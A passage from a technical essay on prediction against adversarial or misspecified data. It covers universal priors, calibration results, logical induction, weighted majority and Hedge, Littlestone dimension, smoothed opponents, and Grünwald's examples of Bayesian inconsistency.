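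Sterkenburg finds the ideal too permissive to guide anyone. Any computable predictor, however poor, counts as an approximation of it for some choice of universal machine and limits. The advice to approximate the ideal then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that Sven Neth posed in 2023. Defenders of universal priors might answer the objection about the choice of machine by saying that all universal priors converge, and the objection about incomputability by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't give both answers, because the approximations need not converge.

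By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation to a universal prior gives probability zero to its own diagonal sequence, which another approximation may give positive probability. In the simplest case, the predictor always forecasts 1/2 and its diagonal sequence is all zeros. On that sequence, a second predictor that starts with some weight on "all zeros" soon becomes almost certain that the next bit is 0, while the first still forecasts 1/2, however much data they share. One could accept only approximations that agree on which sequences have probability zero, but then all of them would rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which a universal prior was supposed to avoid.

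The dilemma seems sound, although an approximation that mixes computable predictors keeps its regret bound against each of them, even on the diagonal sequence computed from its own forecasts.

### How complex a good predictor must be

Even if no program can learn every computable sequence, one might still learn all the simple ones. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, worked out how complex such a program must be. Legg's predictors guess the next bit rather than giving probabilities, and a predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

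A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that starts with a billion random bits and continues with zeros. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least n minus a constant. Putnam's construction uses the predictor to compute a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong, so that sequence must be more complex than n bits. The sequence is also at most a constant more complex than the predictor, which gives the bound.

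Legg also shows that a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits is enough, given unlimited computing time. It stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced k + 1 bits, then predicts the next bit using one that agrees with the data. Without h, there would be no way to determine when to stop waiting for programs that may never produce another bit. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits.

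Predictors that learn every sequence of complexity up to n exist, but beyond some value of n, which Legg puts at around 1,000, no particular predictor can be proved to be one. Otherwise a short program could search the proofs in a formal system until it found such a proof, then output the predictor. That program needs only a constant number of bits, plus about log₂ n bits to specify n. The predictor's complexity would then be far below the n bits it must have, which is a contradiction.

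The opponent also needs more computing time than the predictor. Legg describes a short predictor that, after n bits, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts with the first one whose output matches the bits so far. It learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. To defeat it, the opponent has to run it, which takes on the order of 4^n steps for the nth bit. A LessWrong post, *Logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class*, makes the same point for other time limits. In general, no predictor that runs within a given limit can dominate all the others that do.

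### Calibration

Low log loss is a demanding standard on a hostile sequence, and calibration is a weaker one. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. Uninformative forecasts can be calibrated. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain is as well calibrated as one who gets every day right.

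Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a Bayesian always expects to be calibrated. If any rule selects an infinite set of test days, using only information available before each day to decide whether to include it, then with probability 1 under the forecaster's own prior, the gap between the average forecast probability of rain on those days and the proportion that are rainy tends to zero.

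In the proof, Dawid counts rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and subtracts the forecast from the outcome on each test day. Under the forecaster's beliefs, the expected difference is zero, as in a fair bet. Dawid then divides the difference on the nth test day by n and adds up the results. Each undivided difference has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the running total is at most (1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. A running total of fair bets converges with probability 1 if its variance stays bounded, and a standard lemma then implies that the average undivided difference tends to zero.

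The proof doesn't connect the prior to the actual weather, and Dawid found the result troubling. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that the maximum should exceed with probability 1/2, and over many years the maximum exceeds it on 80 per cent of days. The commonsense response is to raise the forecasts. But the forecaster's prior already fixes the response to every possible record and gives probability zero to such a discrepancy lasting for ever, so the forecaster can correct the error only by abandoning the prior. The conflict would disappear if some prior were calibrated on every possible sequence, which Dawid considered doubtful but not impossible.

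Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no prior guarantees calibrated forecasts in every environment. In the counterexample, the chance of rain depends on the forecast x. It is x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2 and 1 − x if x is above 1/2, so it never equals the forecast.

| Forecast | Actual chance of rain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 30% |
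| 90% | 10% |

The actual chance of rain never equals the forecast, so if a forecaster gives some value infinitely often, the frequency of rain on those days tends to a different number.

The gap is small for forecasts just above one half, since a forecast of 51 per cent leads to a 49 per cent chance of rain. Putnam's steps produce a larger gap. They make it rain on every day with a forecast below 50 per cent and on no other day, so the average error in each group is at least 50 percentage points. Laplace's rule passes a test that pools all the forecasts near 50 per cent, because it rains on half of those days, but fails one that separates the forecasts below 50 per cent from the rest.

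### What a randomized forecaster hides

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated on any sequence. The forecaster draws each forecast at random from a list such as 0, 10, 20, … and 100 per cent. The opponent may know the method, all the earlier draws and the odds for today's draw, but must choose the weather before seeing today's forecast. As Belot (2013) notes in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, randomizing makes no difference if the opponent can see the forecast first.

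In one simple method, the forecaster keeps a tally for each value on the list, equal to the number of rainy days that had that forecast minus the number the forecasts implied. The tally for 0 per cent can't be negative, and the tally for 100 per cent can't be positive. The list must therefore contain two neighbouring values where the lower one's tally is at least zero and the upper one's is at most zero. Suppose the tallies are 3 for 40 per cent, −1 for 50 per cent, and zero for all other values. The forecaster then announces 40 per cent with probability 1/4 and 50 per cent with probability 3/4, so the two tallies cancel on average.

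The sum of the squared tallies, now 10, measures the accumulated miscalibration. An opponent who could see the draw would make it rain after a forecast of 40 per cent and keep it dry after 50 per cent, raising the sum by 1.93 on average. If the draw is hidden, the expected increase is 0.43 with rain and 0.38 without, so the choice of weather hardly matters. In the long run, each tally divided by the total number of days is smaller than the gap between neighbouring forecasts on the list. A forecaster who wants the error to shrink to zero must keep making the list finer.

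Randomizing gives no such protection under log loss, because the expected log loss of a randomly drawn forecast is at least the log loss of the average forecast. An opponent who knows the distribution the forecast is drawn from can choose a bit to which the average forecast gives probability at most 1/2, so the predictor still loses at least one bit per round in expectation.

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can achieve calibration, so calibration is poor evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, instead recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score, the average squared error. In their example, where it rains every other day, a constant forecast of 50 per cent has a Brier score of 1/4 and perfect forecasts have a score of 0.

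### Is failure typical?

Mark Schervish pointed out in 1985 that uncountably many sequences defeat every computable forecaster. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), Dawid replied that these sequences must still be rare in some sense, because every computable Bayesian gives the set of them probability zero. Belot answers with a topological measure of rarity instead.

Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding finite strings of bits. Topologists call a set of sequences meagre if Player 2 can keep the result out of it whatever Player 1 does, and call the sequences outside a meagre set typical. To prevent a forecaster from being calibrated, Player 2 chooses each bit against the forecast, as in Putnam's steps, so each bit differs from the forecast by at least 1/2. After enough of these bits, the average error is at least 1/4 either on the days with forecasts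 below 1/2 or on the other days, and Player 2 ends the turn. Player 2 can do this infinitely often, so the forecaster is not calibrated on the resulting sequence.

The set of sequences on which any given forecaster is calibrated is therefore meagre. There are only countably many computable forecasters, so none of them is calibrated on a typical sequence. Belot objects that Bayesianism requires people to be certain they will succeed at a task while knowing that success is rare and failure typical among the possibilities they consider.

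Joseph Kadane had already defended this certainty in a comment published with Dawid's 1982 paper. Coherence requires only that a person's beliefs fit together, so someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no others is coherent. Kadane saw nothing unreasonable in expecting to learn, in the infinitely distant future, everything about tomorrow's rain except what is irreducibly random. He added that no finite record can contradict a belief about a limit.

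Topological typicality is also a poor guide to which sequences to expect when nobody is interfering. In the same game, Player 2 can keep adding longer runs of ones and zeros, so the proportion of ones in a typical sequence never converges, whereas for tosses of a fair coin it converges to 1/2 with probability 1. Belot's result describes what someone can achieve by intervening repeatedly, so it is more relevant to a predictor facing an adversary than to one forecasting the weather.

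### Logical induction

*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets a goal that a computable method can reach without randomizing. The method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output, while a separate process gradually proves theorems.

The probability of a statement acts as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day, and it is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means under truth values that the theorems proved so far do not rule out. A logical inductor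 is a method whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this, though it is far too slow for practical use. It goes through a list of all the efficient traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them with weights, much as a Bayesian mixture combines hypotheses. Every day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit, whichever statements turn out true. Such prices exist because the rules require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. If the combined trader wants to buy, the algorithm can raise the price until the demand disappears or the price reaches a dollar, where buying can't make a profit.

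A version of Putnam's opponent shows why continuity matters. Suppose each day there is a new statement that is true if and only if its own price that day is below 50 cents. A trader who bought a share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one otherwise would gain at least 50 cents a day. The rules exclude this trader because its orders jump from buying to selling at 50 cents. A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents and smoothly reduce its order to nothing as the price rises to 50 cents. The algorithm can set the price so close to 50 cents that this trader buys almost nothing.

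The prices of these statements approach 50 cents, so the method still loses about one bit on each. The criterion allows this loss because no efficient trader can profit from it.

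## An opponent who marks yes-or-no guesses

Under log loss, a predictor with no information about the next bit can forecast 1/2 and lose one bit. It cannot hedge this way when it must name the next bit and the opponent marks each guess right or wrong. Regret can then grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with only two hypotheses in the class.

Learning theorists study this game as prediction with expert advice. An expert is any rule that recommends a guess in each round, so every hypothesis can serve as one. Suppose there are two experts, "always 0" and "always 1", and the opponent answers each guess with the opposite bit. Over 1,000 rounds, any deterministic predictor makes 1,000 errors. Exactly one expert is wrong in each round, so the two experts make 1,000 errors between them, and the better one makes at most 500. The predictor's regret is therefore at least 500.

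A Bayesian mixture that guesses the likelier bit is deterministic, so it fails in the same way, however good its forecasts are under log loss. For example, Laplace's rule has low regret under log loss on the sequence 0101… But if it has to guess each bit, and guesses 1 when both are equally likely, it gets every bit wrong.

### Weighted majority

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) gives each expert a positive weight and guesses the bit with more total weight behind it. When the guess is wrong, the algorithm multiplies the weight of every expert that recommended it by a fixed factor β < 1. One such error eliminates an expert if β = 0, but a higher β lets a good expert survive an occasional error.

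The bound on errors follows from two facts about the total weight, which we can take to be 1 at the start. Whenever the algorithm errs, at least half of the weight was behind the wrong bit, so the total falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. But the total can never be less than the weight of any one expert, which is at least wβ^m if the expert started with weight w and has made m errors. The algorithm's number of errors is therefore at most

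[log(1/w) + m log(1/β)] / log(2/(1 + β)).

For β = 1/2 and N experts with equal weights, this bound is about 2.41 (m + log₂ N). If the best of 1,000 experts makes 10 errors, the algorithm makes at most 48, no matter who chose the bits. In the game with two experts, however, the better expert may make 500 errors. The bound is then 1,207, which is more than the number of rounds.

Moving β closer to 1 lowers the multiplier on m towards 2 but raises the multiplier on log N. Littlestone and Warmuth prove that no deterministic predictor can get the multiplier on m below 2. For any class with at least two hypotheses, an opponent can force the predictor to make two more errors for every error it allows the best hypothesis to make.

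### Hedge

Randomizing the guess removes this factor of two. Littlestone and Warmuth analyse a randomized version of their algorithm, and Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extend it to any losses between 0 and 1 under the name Hedge. Their illustration is a gambler who divides his stake among friends according to how well each has been betting. For yes-or-no guesses, the method works as follows:

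1. Give each expert a positive starting weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. In each round, draw an expert at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and make the guess it recommends.
3. After seeing the answer, multiply the weight of each expert that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a positive number called the learning rate.

The opponent may know the method and all the current weights, but must choose the bit before the draw. For N experts with equal starting weights and T rounds, the best learning rate is √(8 ln N / T), and the expected regret is then at most √(T ln N / 2). With two experts and 1,000 rounds, the rate is 0.0745 and the expected regret is at most 18.6, compared with at least 500 for a deterministic predictor. The actual number of errors can be higher than expected by chance, with a standard deviation of up to about 16.

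Freund and Schapire also apply Hedge to repeated games such as rock, paper, scissors, with one expert for each move. In the limit, the player's average loss is no higher than the loss minimax play would guarantee. This holds even if the player doesn't know the rules and the opponent knows both the rules and the player's algorithm.

### Why a learning rate of 1 is too high

The derivation of Hedge's bound in de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, shows where the learning rate comes in. Their calculation uses equal starting weights, but the same steps work for any expert with starting weight w:

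1. Define the mix loss of a round as −(1/η) ln(p₁e^(−ηℓ₁) + p₂e^(−ηℓ₂) + …), where pᵢ is expert i's current share of the weight and ℓᵢ is its loss in that round. The sum inside the logarithm is the factor by which the total weight shrinks.
2. Add up the mix losses over all rounds. The result is −(1/η) times the logarithm of the final total weight. That total is at least we^(−ηL) for an expert with total loss L, so the total mix loss is at most L + ln(1/w)/η.
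3. Hedge's expected loss in a round is the weighted average of the experts' losses. By an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, it exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8.
4. Over T rounds, the regret against that expert is therefore at most ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8.

Step 2 uses dominance again, replacing a sum with one of its terms. For log loss in nats, e^(−ℓᵢ) is the probability that expert i gave to what happened. At a learning rate of 1, the weights are then the Bayesian posterior, and the mix loss is exactly the log loss of the Bayesian mixture. Step 3 therefore loses nothing, which leaves the familiar log-loss bound of ln(1/w).

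With yes-or-no guesses, step 3 adds a term to the bound. At a learning rate of 1, this term is T/8, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The table gives Hedge's expected regret over 1,000 rounds with the experts "always 0" and "always 1", and shows that this growth is not just a weakness of the proof.

| Learning rate | Opponent always plays 1 | Opponent always plays the bit Hedge is less likely to guess | Upper bound |
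|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69.6 | 1.2 | 70.6 |
| 0.0745 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 115.5 | 125.7 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 250 | None |

At a low rate, Hedge is slow to learn that one expert is always right. If the rate is high, Hedge reacts so strongly to each answer that the opponent can exploit the reaction in the next round. For example, at a rate of 1, after a single 0, Hedge guesses 0 again with probability 0.73, and the opponent plays 1. The two experts have then made the same number of errors, so the opponent can do this again, adding 0.23 to the regret every two rounds for as long as the game lasts. With an unlimited rate, Hedge follows whichever expert has made the fewest errors so far, breaking ties at random.

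Hedge's weights still have a Bayesian reading. Multiplying a wrong expert's weight by e^(−1) is the correct update for someone who believes that the best expert is right 73 per cent of the time, independently in each round. At the learning rate of 0.0745, the figure is 52 per cent. But the predictor gets this figure from the length of the game and the number of experts, not from a belief about how reliable the experts are. Terenin and Negrea (2025) therefore describe the update as similar to Bayesian learning but not an instance of it, because the learning rate makes the predictor trust the data less (*An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*).

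Distrusting the data can increase regret when nobody is manipulating them. If the experts' losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one expert is better on average, following the leader has bounded regret, because the leader changes only finitely often. Versions of Hedge tuned for the worst case typically still have regret of order √T on such data. De Rooij and colleagues' AdaHedge method instead adapts the learning rate, setting it to ln N divided by the accumulated excess in step 3, which the predictor can calculate as the game proceeds. The rate starts at infinity and falls only as the excess grows. Another method, FlipFlop, alternates between AdaHedge and following the leader, and its regret is within a constant factor of the smaller of the leader's regret and AdaHedge's guarantee.

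### Mixability

The two kinds of loss differ in mixability. A loss is mixable at rate η if the predictor can always avoid the excess in step 3. That is, whatever the experts recommend and however the weight is divided among them, some single prediction has a loss no greater than the mix loss, whichever outcome occurs.

Vladimir Vovk's aggregating algorithm makes such a prediction in every round. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (Reid, Frongillo and Williamson, 2014) explains that the algorithm's regret against the best of N experts is at most ln N / η for a game of any length, and that under log loss the algorithm reduces to Bayesian updating. Vovk also proved that a predictor can achieve a constant regret bound only if the loss is mixable.

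Two experts who disagree are enough to show that yes-or-no loss is not mixable. If they have equal weight, the mix loss at a rate of 1 is 0.38 for either bit. A predictor who guesses 1 with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p if the bit is 1 and p if it is 0, so the expected loss is at least 0.5 for one of the bits. Lowering the rate brings the mix loss closer to 0.5 but never up to it. Under squared error, a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of only 0.25 on either bit, which is below the mix loss of 0.38. Squared error is mixable, so the opponent's advantage comes from how yes-or-no loss penalizes intermediate forecasts.

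Bayesian updating and Vovk's algorithm both choose new weights that minimize the experts' average loss plus a penalty for moving away from the old weights. Both use KL divergence as the penalty, and replacing it doesn't solve the problem with yes-or-no guesses. Reid and colleagues show that other penalties can also yield constant regret, but Mhammedi (2018) proves in *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* that they do so only for losses that are already mixable in Vovk's sense, and that KL divergence gives the lowest worst-case regret.

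### Simplicity weights

The bound ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8 allows unequal starting weights, which Freund and Schapire describe as a prior. If an expert takes K bits to specify and has weight 2^−K, then ln(1/w) is about 0.69K. The best learning rate for competing with that expert is √(8 ln(1/w)/T), which is higher for a complex expert than for a simple one. The predictor doesn't know in advance which expert will be best, so it can't know which rate to use.

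No algorithm can update the weights of infinitely many experts, so Littlestone and Warmuth start with a few experts and add more as errors accumulate. If the i-th expert has weight 1/(i(i+1)), the number of active experts can grow exponentially with the number of errors. If each weight is half the one before, the number of active experts grows only linearly, but the error bound for the i-th expert rises in proportion to i instead of log i.

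Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, handle a countable list with arbitrary weights by adding randomness to the experts' scores. Each expert has a complexity k, measured in nats, and a weight of e^(−k). In each round, the predictor draws a random bonus q for every expert from an exponential distribution with mean 1. It then follows the expert with the smallest value of

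past loss + (k − q)/η.

The penalty k/η keeps the predictor from following an obscure expert that has been right so far by chance. The bonus makes the leader unpredictable.

To bound the regret, Hutter and Poland imagine a predictor that includes the current round's losses in its scores before choosing an expert. Its expected total loss exceeds that of an expert with complexity k by at most k/η. The real predictor has to choose without those losses, but including them would change each score by at most 1. With an exponential bonus, this changes the chance of following any given expert by a factor of at most e^η. The real predictor's expected loss in each round is therefore at most e^η times the imaginary one's.

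With a learning rate of 1/√t in round t, the regret is at most √T (k + 2). For an expert that takes 100 bits to specify, k is 69.3, so over a million rounds the bound is about 71,300 errors. Hutter and Poland improve on this by grouping experts of similar complexity, running the method within each group at a suitable rate, and then running it again to choose among the groups. The bound is then roughly 2√(2Tk) when k is large, and their full formula gives about 34,700 errors. Hedge's regret would be at most 5,900 errors, but only if the predictor knew the length of the game and the best expert's complexity in advance. Under log loss, a mixture's regret against the same expert is at most 100 bits in total.

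These bounds also hold against an adaptive opponent if the predictor draws new bonuses in every round. If it drew them only at the start, an opponent who watched its choices could eventually infer them and force a large loss.

Ordinary Bayesian prediction needs no lowered learning rate or randomness if the data come from a hypothesis in the class. Hutter and Poland quote a bound that Hutter proved in 2003 for a Bayesian who always makes the guess with the lowest expected loss. If the environment is a probability measure with complexity k, in nats, and a predictor that knows this measure has an expected loss of L, the Bayesian's expected loss is at most L + 2√(Lk) + 2k. A computable environment that takes 100 bits to specify has a k of about 69. If L is 10,000 errors, the Bayesian is expected to make at most about 1,800 more. If the environment is deterministic, L is 0 and the Bayesian is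 expected to make at most 2k errors, or about 139.

A sequence that contradicts every guess lies outside the mixture's class, as in Putnam's argument, so Hutter's bound does not apply to it. Hutter and Poland's regret bounds have the same form with a larger constant, but they hold on every sequence.

### Learning a threshold from hostile questions

So far the opponent could play any bit. Now suppose the opponent picks the questions, but all the answers must fit a single hypothesis in the class. Each hypothesis is a threshold from 0 to 1. In each round the opponent names a point, the predictor guesses whether it is at or above the threshold, and the opponent gives the answer.

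The opponent first asks about the point 1/2. If the predictor guesses "above", the opponent answers "below", which means the threshold is greater than 1/2, and asks about 3/4 next. If the predictor guesses "below", the opponent answers "above" and asks about 1/4. The opponent can keep halving the interval and make every guess wrong, while leaving some threshold that fits all the answers. After 20 errors, the remaining interval is about a millionth of the line, but it still contains infinitely many thresholds. So no bound on the number of errors holds for all thresholds. Randomizing can at best halve the expected number of errors, because the opponent can always give whichever answer the predictor is less likely to guess.

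The same class is easy if the questions are independent draws from one distribution. A predictor who uses any threshold that fits the data can err only when a new point lands between the highest "below" and the lowest "above" seen so far. The new point is then the nearest to the true threshold on its side. At most two of the first n points can be, so the probability of an error in round n is at most 2/n, and the expected number of errors over 1,000 rounds is below 15.

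A simplicity prior offers some protection even against hostile questions. Each threshold in a countable list, such as all the fractions, gets a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each answer eliminates the thresholds that contradict it, and the predictor makes the guess favoured by most of the remaining weight. This is weighted majority with β = 0, and a Bayesian with these hypotheses would do the same. Each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, but no answer can eliminate the true threshold. If the true threshold has weight w, the predictor therefore makes at most log₂(1/w) errors, whatever the questions.

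With weights 2^−K, the learner makes at most K errors if the correct threshold takes K bits to specify. The opponent can still force an error in every round, but after n errors the thresholds that fit all the answers so far have a total weight of at most 2^−n, so each takes at least n bits to specify. If the opponent forces errors forever, no threshold on the list fits all the answers.

The bound depends on the order of the list. If the i-th threshold has weight 1/(i(i+1)), the bound is about 2 log₂ i errors. Littlestone and Warmuth, following earlier work by Barzdin and Freivalds, show that for any computable list of hypotheses, suitable weights reduce the number of errors on the i-th hypothesis to about log₂ i + log₂ log i. For some lists, every predictor exceeds this number infinitely often.

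They also show that no deterministic predictor improves on weighted halving in finite classes where the opponent can find a question for every possible split of the hypotheses. If a deterministic predictor makes at most Mᵢ errors on each hypothesis i in such a class, weighted halving with weights proportional to 2^(−Mᵢ) meets the same bounds. Any error bounds a deterministic predictor can achieve there therefore correspond to a choice of prior. Thresholds don't meet this condition, because a question about a point can only separate the thresholds to its left from those to its right.

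Halving relies on every answer being correct, since one false answer can eliminate the true hypothesis. If some answers may be false, the predictor needs a β above 0, and the opponent can again force at least two extra errors for each false answer.

### Littlestone dimension

The opponent's strategy of halving the interval is an example of what Littlestone and Warmuth call a mistake tree. Each branching point of the tree is a question, its two branches are the possible answers, and for every path, some hypothesis in the class fits all the answers along it. If the tree is complete, with d questions on every path, an opponent can force d errors by starting at the top and always taking the branch that contradicts the guess. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of its deepest complete tree, or infinity if there are complete trees of every depth.

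*When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) states that if the answers always fit some hypothesis in the class, a single bound on the number of errors exists for the whole class exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The smallest such bound equals the dimension. For 1,024 thresholds the dimension is 10, and for all the thresholds on a line it is infinite.

An infinite class can still have a small dimension. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" at one unknown point on the line and "no" everywhere else. A predictor who guesses "no" until corrected makes at most one error, because that error reveals the point, so the dimension is 1.

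A weaker requirement is that the predictor make finitely many errors on each target, with a limit that may depend on the target. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* proves that some predictor achieves this exactly when the class is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension. Any countable class qualifies, because each hypothesis by itself is a class of dimension 0. Solomonoff's approach covers this countable case.

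Some uncountable classes also qualify. One example is the class of all hypotheses in which "yes" is correct at only finitely many points. This class has infinite dimension and is too large for a prior to give every hypothesis positive weight, but it is the union of the classes with at most one such point, at most two, and so on, each of which has finite dimension. In general, the predictor can work through a list of finite-dimensional classes, discarding each one after making more errors than that class's dimension allows. The class of thresholds at all real numbers does not qualify, because any set of thresholds with finite dimension is finite, and a countable union of finite sets cannot include every real number. So for every predictor, there is at least one real threshold for which the number of errors has no finite limit.

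### Smoothed opponents

To keep halving the interval, the opponent must place questions with unlimited precision. A smoothed opponent can't do this. In each round it chooses a probability distribution from which the question is drawn at random, and the density of that distribution can be at most 1/σ times that of a fixed reference distribution. When σ is 1, the opponent must use the reference distribution, and when σ is near 0, it can place questions almost exactly where it wants.

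*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) summarizes recent results under this restriction. Learning from a smoothed opponent becomes as easy as learning from independent random examples, so classes such as thresholds are learnable again despite their infinite Littlestone dimension. Efficient algorithms also exist if the predictor has a subroutine that finds the best hypothesis for a given dataset.

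For thresholds, suppose the reference distribution is uniform on the line and the predictor is a Bayesian with a uniform prior. Each question inside the interval of thresholds that still fit the answers splits it in two, and the predictor gives the answer that the longer part implies. An error rules out that part, so it at least halves the interval. After at most log₂(T/σ) errors, rounded up, the interval's length is no more than σ/T. In each later round, a question lands inside it with probability at most 1/T, so the expected number of further errors is at most 1.

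With 1,000 rounds and σ = 0.1, the expected number of errors is therefore at most 15. If the opponent can concentrate its questions on a millionth of the line, the limit rises only to 31.

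## Coin and regression models that leave out the truth

An opponent can mislead a Bayesian without choosing each bit, by drawing the bits from a source outside the hypothesis class, such as a fair coin. Suppose the class contains only two coins, one that lands heads with probability 1/4 and one with probability 3/4, and the prior gives them equal weight. Each head multiplies the posterior odds in favour of the 3/4 coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds are 3 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails.

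After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the difference between the number of heads and tails has a standard deviation of 10. Ten more heads than tails gives odds of 59,049 to 1 for the 3/4 coin, and ten more tails than heads gives the same odds for the 1/4 coin. In either case the Bayesian is almost certain of one hypothesis, although both are false and equally far from the truth. The favourite also keeps changing. On average, the hypotheses tie about 7 times in the first 100 tosses and 79 times in the first 10,000, and half of these ties lead to a change of favourite.

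Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) analyse a similar pair of coins in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They connect the example to what Ziheng Yang called the fair balance paradox, which Yang suspected of causing overconfident conclusions about evolutionary trees.

The log-loss regret bound still holds here, so the mixture loses at most one bit more than the better of the two hypotheses. But over 100 tosses each hypothesis loses about 121 bits on average and the mixture about 115, while always forecasting 1/2 loses 100. Adding the fair coin to the class would solve the problem, in line with Ryabko's advice to choose a class that contains the source, but in many applications nobody knows how to write down such a class.

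### The nearest hypothesis

Statisticians have known since the 1960s that when the class leaves out the truth, the posterior concentrates, under suitable conditions, on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the true source. With independent draws, the log odds in favor of the closer of two hypotheses grow on average by the difference between their divergences each round. For a true bias of 0.6, the 3/4 coin is closer than the 1/4 coin by 0.32 bits per toss, so the typical odds in its favor after 100 tosses are about 3.5 billion to 1. If the true coin is fair, the difference is zero and the odds change only by chance.

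Even when one hypothesis is nearest to the truth, the posterior can take longer to concentrate on it than it would if that hypothesis were true. After 50 tosses of a coin with bias 0.6, there is about a 6 per cent chance that the 1/4 hypothesis is still ahead of the 3/4 hypothesis, compared with about 1 in 26,000 if the bias were 3/4.

The nearest hypothesis has the lowest expected log loss in the class, but it can do badly at other tasks. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) give the example of fitting a normal distribution to data that are not normal. The nearest normal distribution has the correct mean and standard deviation, but it can underestimate the probability of an event six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of 14 million. They concede that such an extreme mismatch would be obvious from the data. A source that looks normal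 in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails would be much harder to detect, and the tails determine how often catastrophes happen.

### Regression with points that are too good

Grünwald and van Ommen designed data on which Bayesian linear regression with a false model fails to predict well, even though the hypothesis nearest the truth is also the one with the lowest squared error.

Each observation consists of an outcome Y and a list of 50 or 100 variables X₁, X₂, …. In the control experiment, the variables are independent and standard normal, and Y is 0.1(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus normal noise with variance 1/40. In the main experiment, a fair coin is flipped for each observation. If it lands heads, Y and all the variables are exactly zero. If it lands tails, the observation is generated as in the control but with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average noise variance is still 1/40.

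The Bayesian averages over a series of models. Model p predicts Y from a constant and the first p variables, and assumes normal noise with the same variance for every observation. Only the noise assumption is false. Model 4, with the correct coefficients and a variance of 1/40, is nearest to the truth in KL divergence and has the lowest squared error.

The prior weight of model p is proportional to 1/((p + 2)(ln(p + 2))²), which mildly favours models with few variables. The coefficients have normal priors centred on zero, and the prior for the noise variance is broad and based on the true value of 1/40. Equal weights on all models gave indistinguishable results.

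Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs. In the control experiment, Bayesian inference predicted well, settled on the right model and estimated its own accuracy correctly with both 50 and 100 variables. In the main experiment, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables. With 50 variables, the squared error was about three times the best possible until about 100 observations, and Bayesian inference underestimated it. Performance eventually recovered, but with 100 variables this took far more data. This suggests, but does not prove, that with infinitely many variables it would never recover.

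The zeros that cause this failure lie exactly on the correct regression line. In a variant with polynomials of degree up to 50 and 100 observations, a Bayesian trained only on the 50 observations that were not zeros predicted very well. Adding the 50 zeros made the predictions much worse.

The effect shrinks if the easy points are scattered slightly around zero. One widely used prior avoided the effect, but it also failed when the share of easy points was higher. Cross-validation and two standard model selection criteria, AIC and BIC, also had severe problems. Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

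### A classifier that never settles

Grünwald and Langford's earlier paper, *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proves that a Bayesian can fail forever, though in a more artificial problem. A learner has to guess a yes-or-no label from an infinite list of clues, and each classifier in the class repeats one clue.

Suppose the first clue is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The other clues are correct on easy examples, but on hard ones each is wrong with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. If 60 per cent of examples are hard, each of these clues is wrong 30 per cent of the time. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner represents each classifier by the hypothesis that the classifier errs at random at some fixed rate, regardless of the other clues. All these hypotheses are false, because the other clues give further information about the label.

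After 1,000 examples, about 600 have been hard. Each of the worse classifiers has a probability of 2^−600 of having been right on all of them. But the list is infinite, so at least one of roughly the first 2^600 classifiers probably has a perfect record. A simplicity prior gives that classifier a weight not much below 2^−600, which amounts to a penalty of little more than 600 bits. The best classifier can have a large prior weight, but its errors add about 722 bits of log loss. The posterior therefore favours the classifier with the perfect record, which will be wrong on 30 per cent of new examples. When it eventually errs, another from further down the list replaces it.

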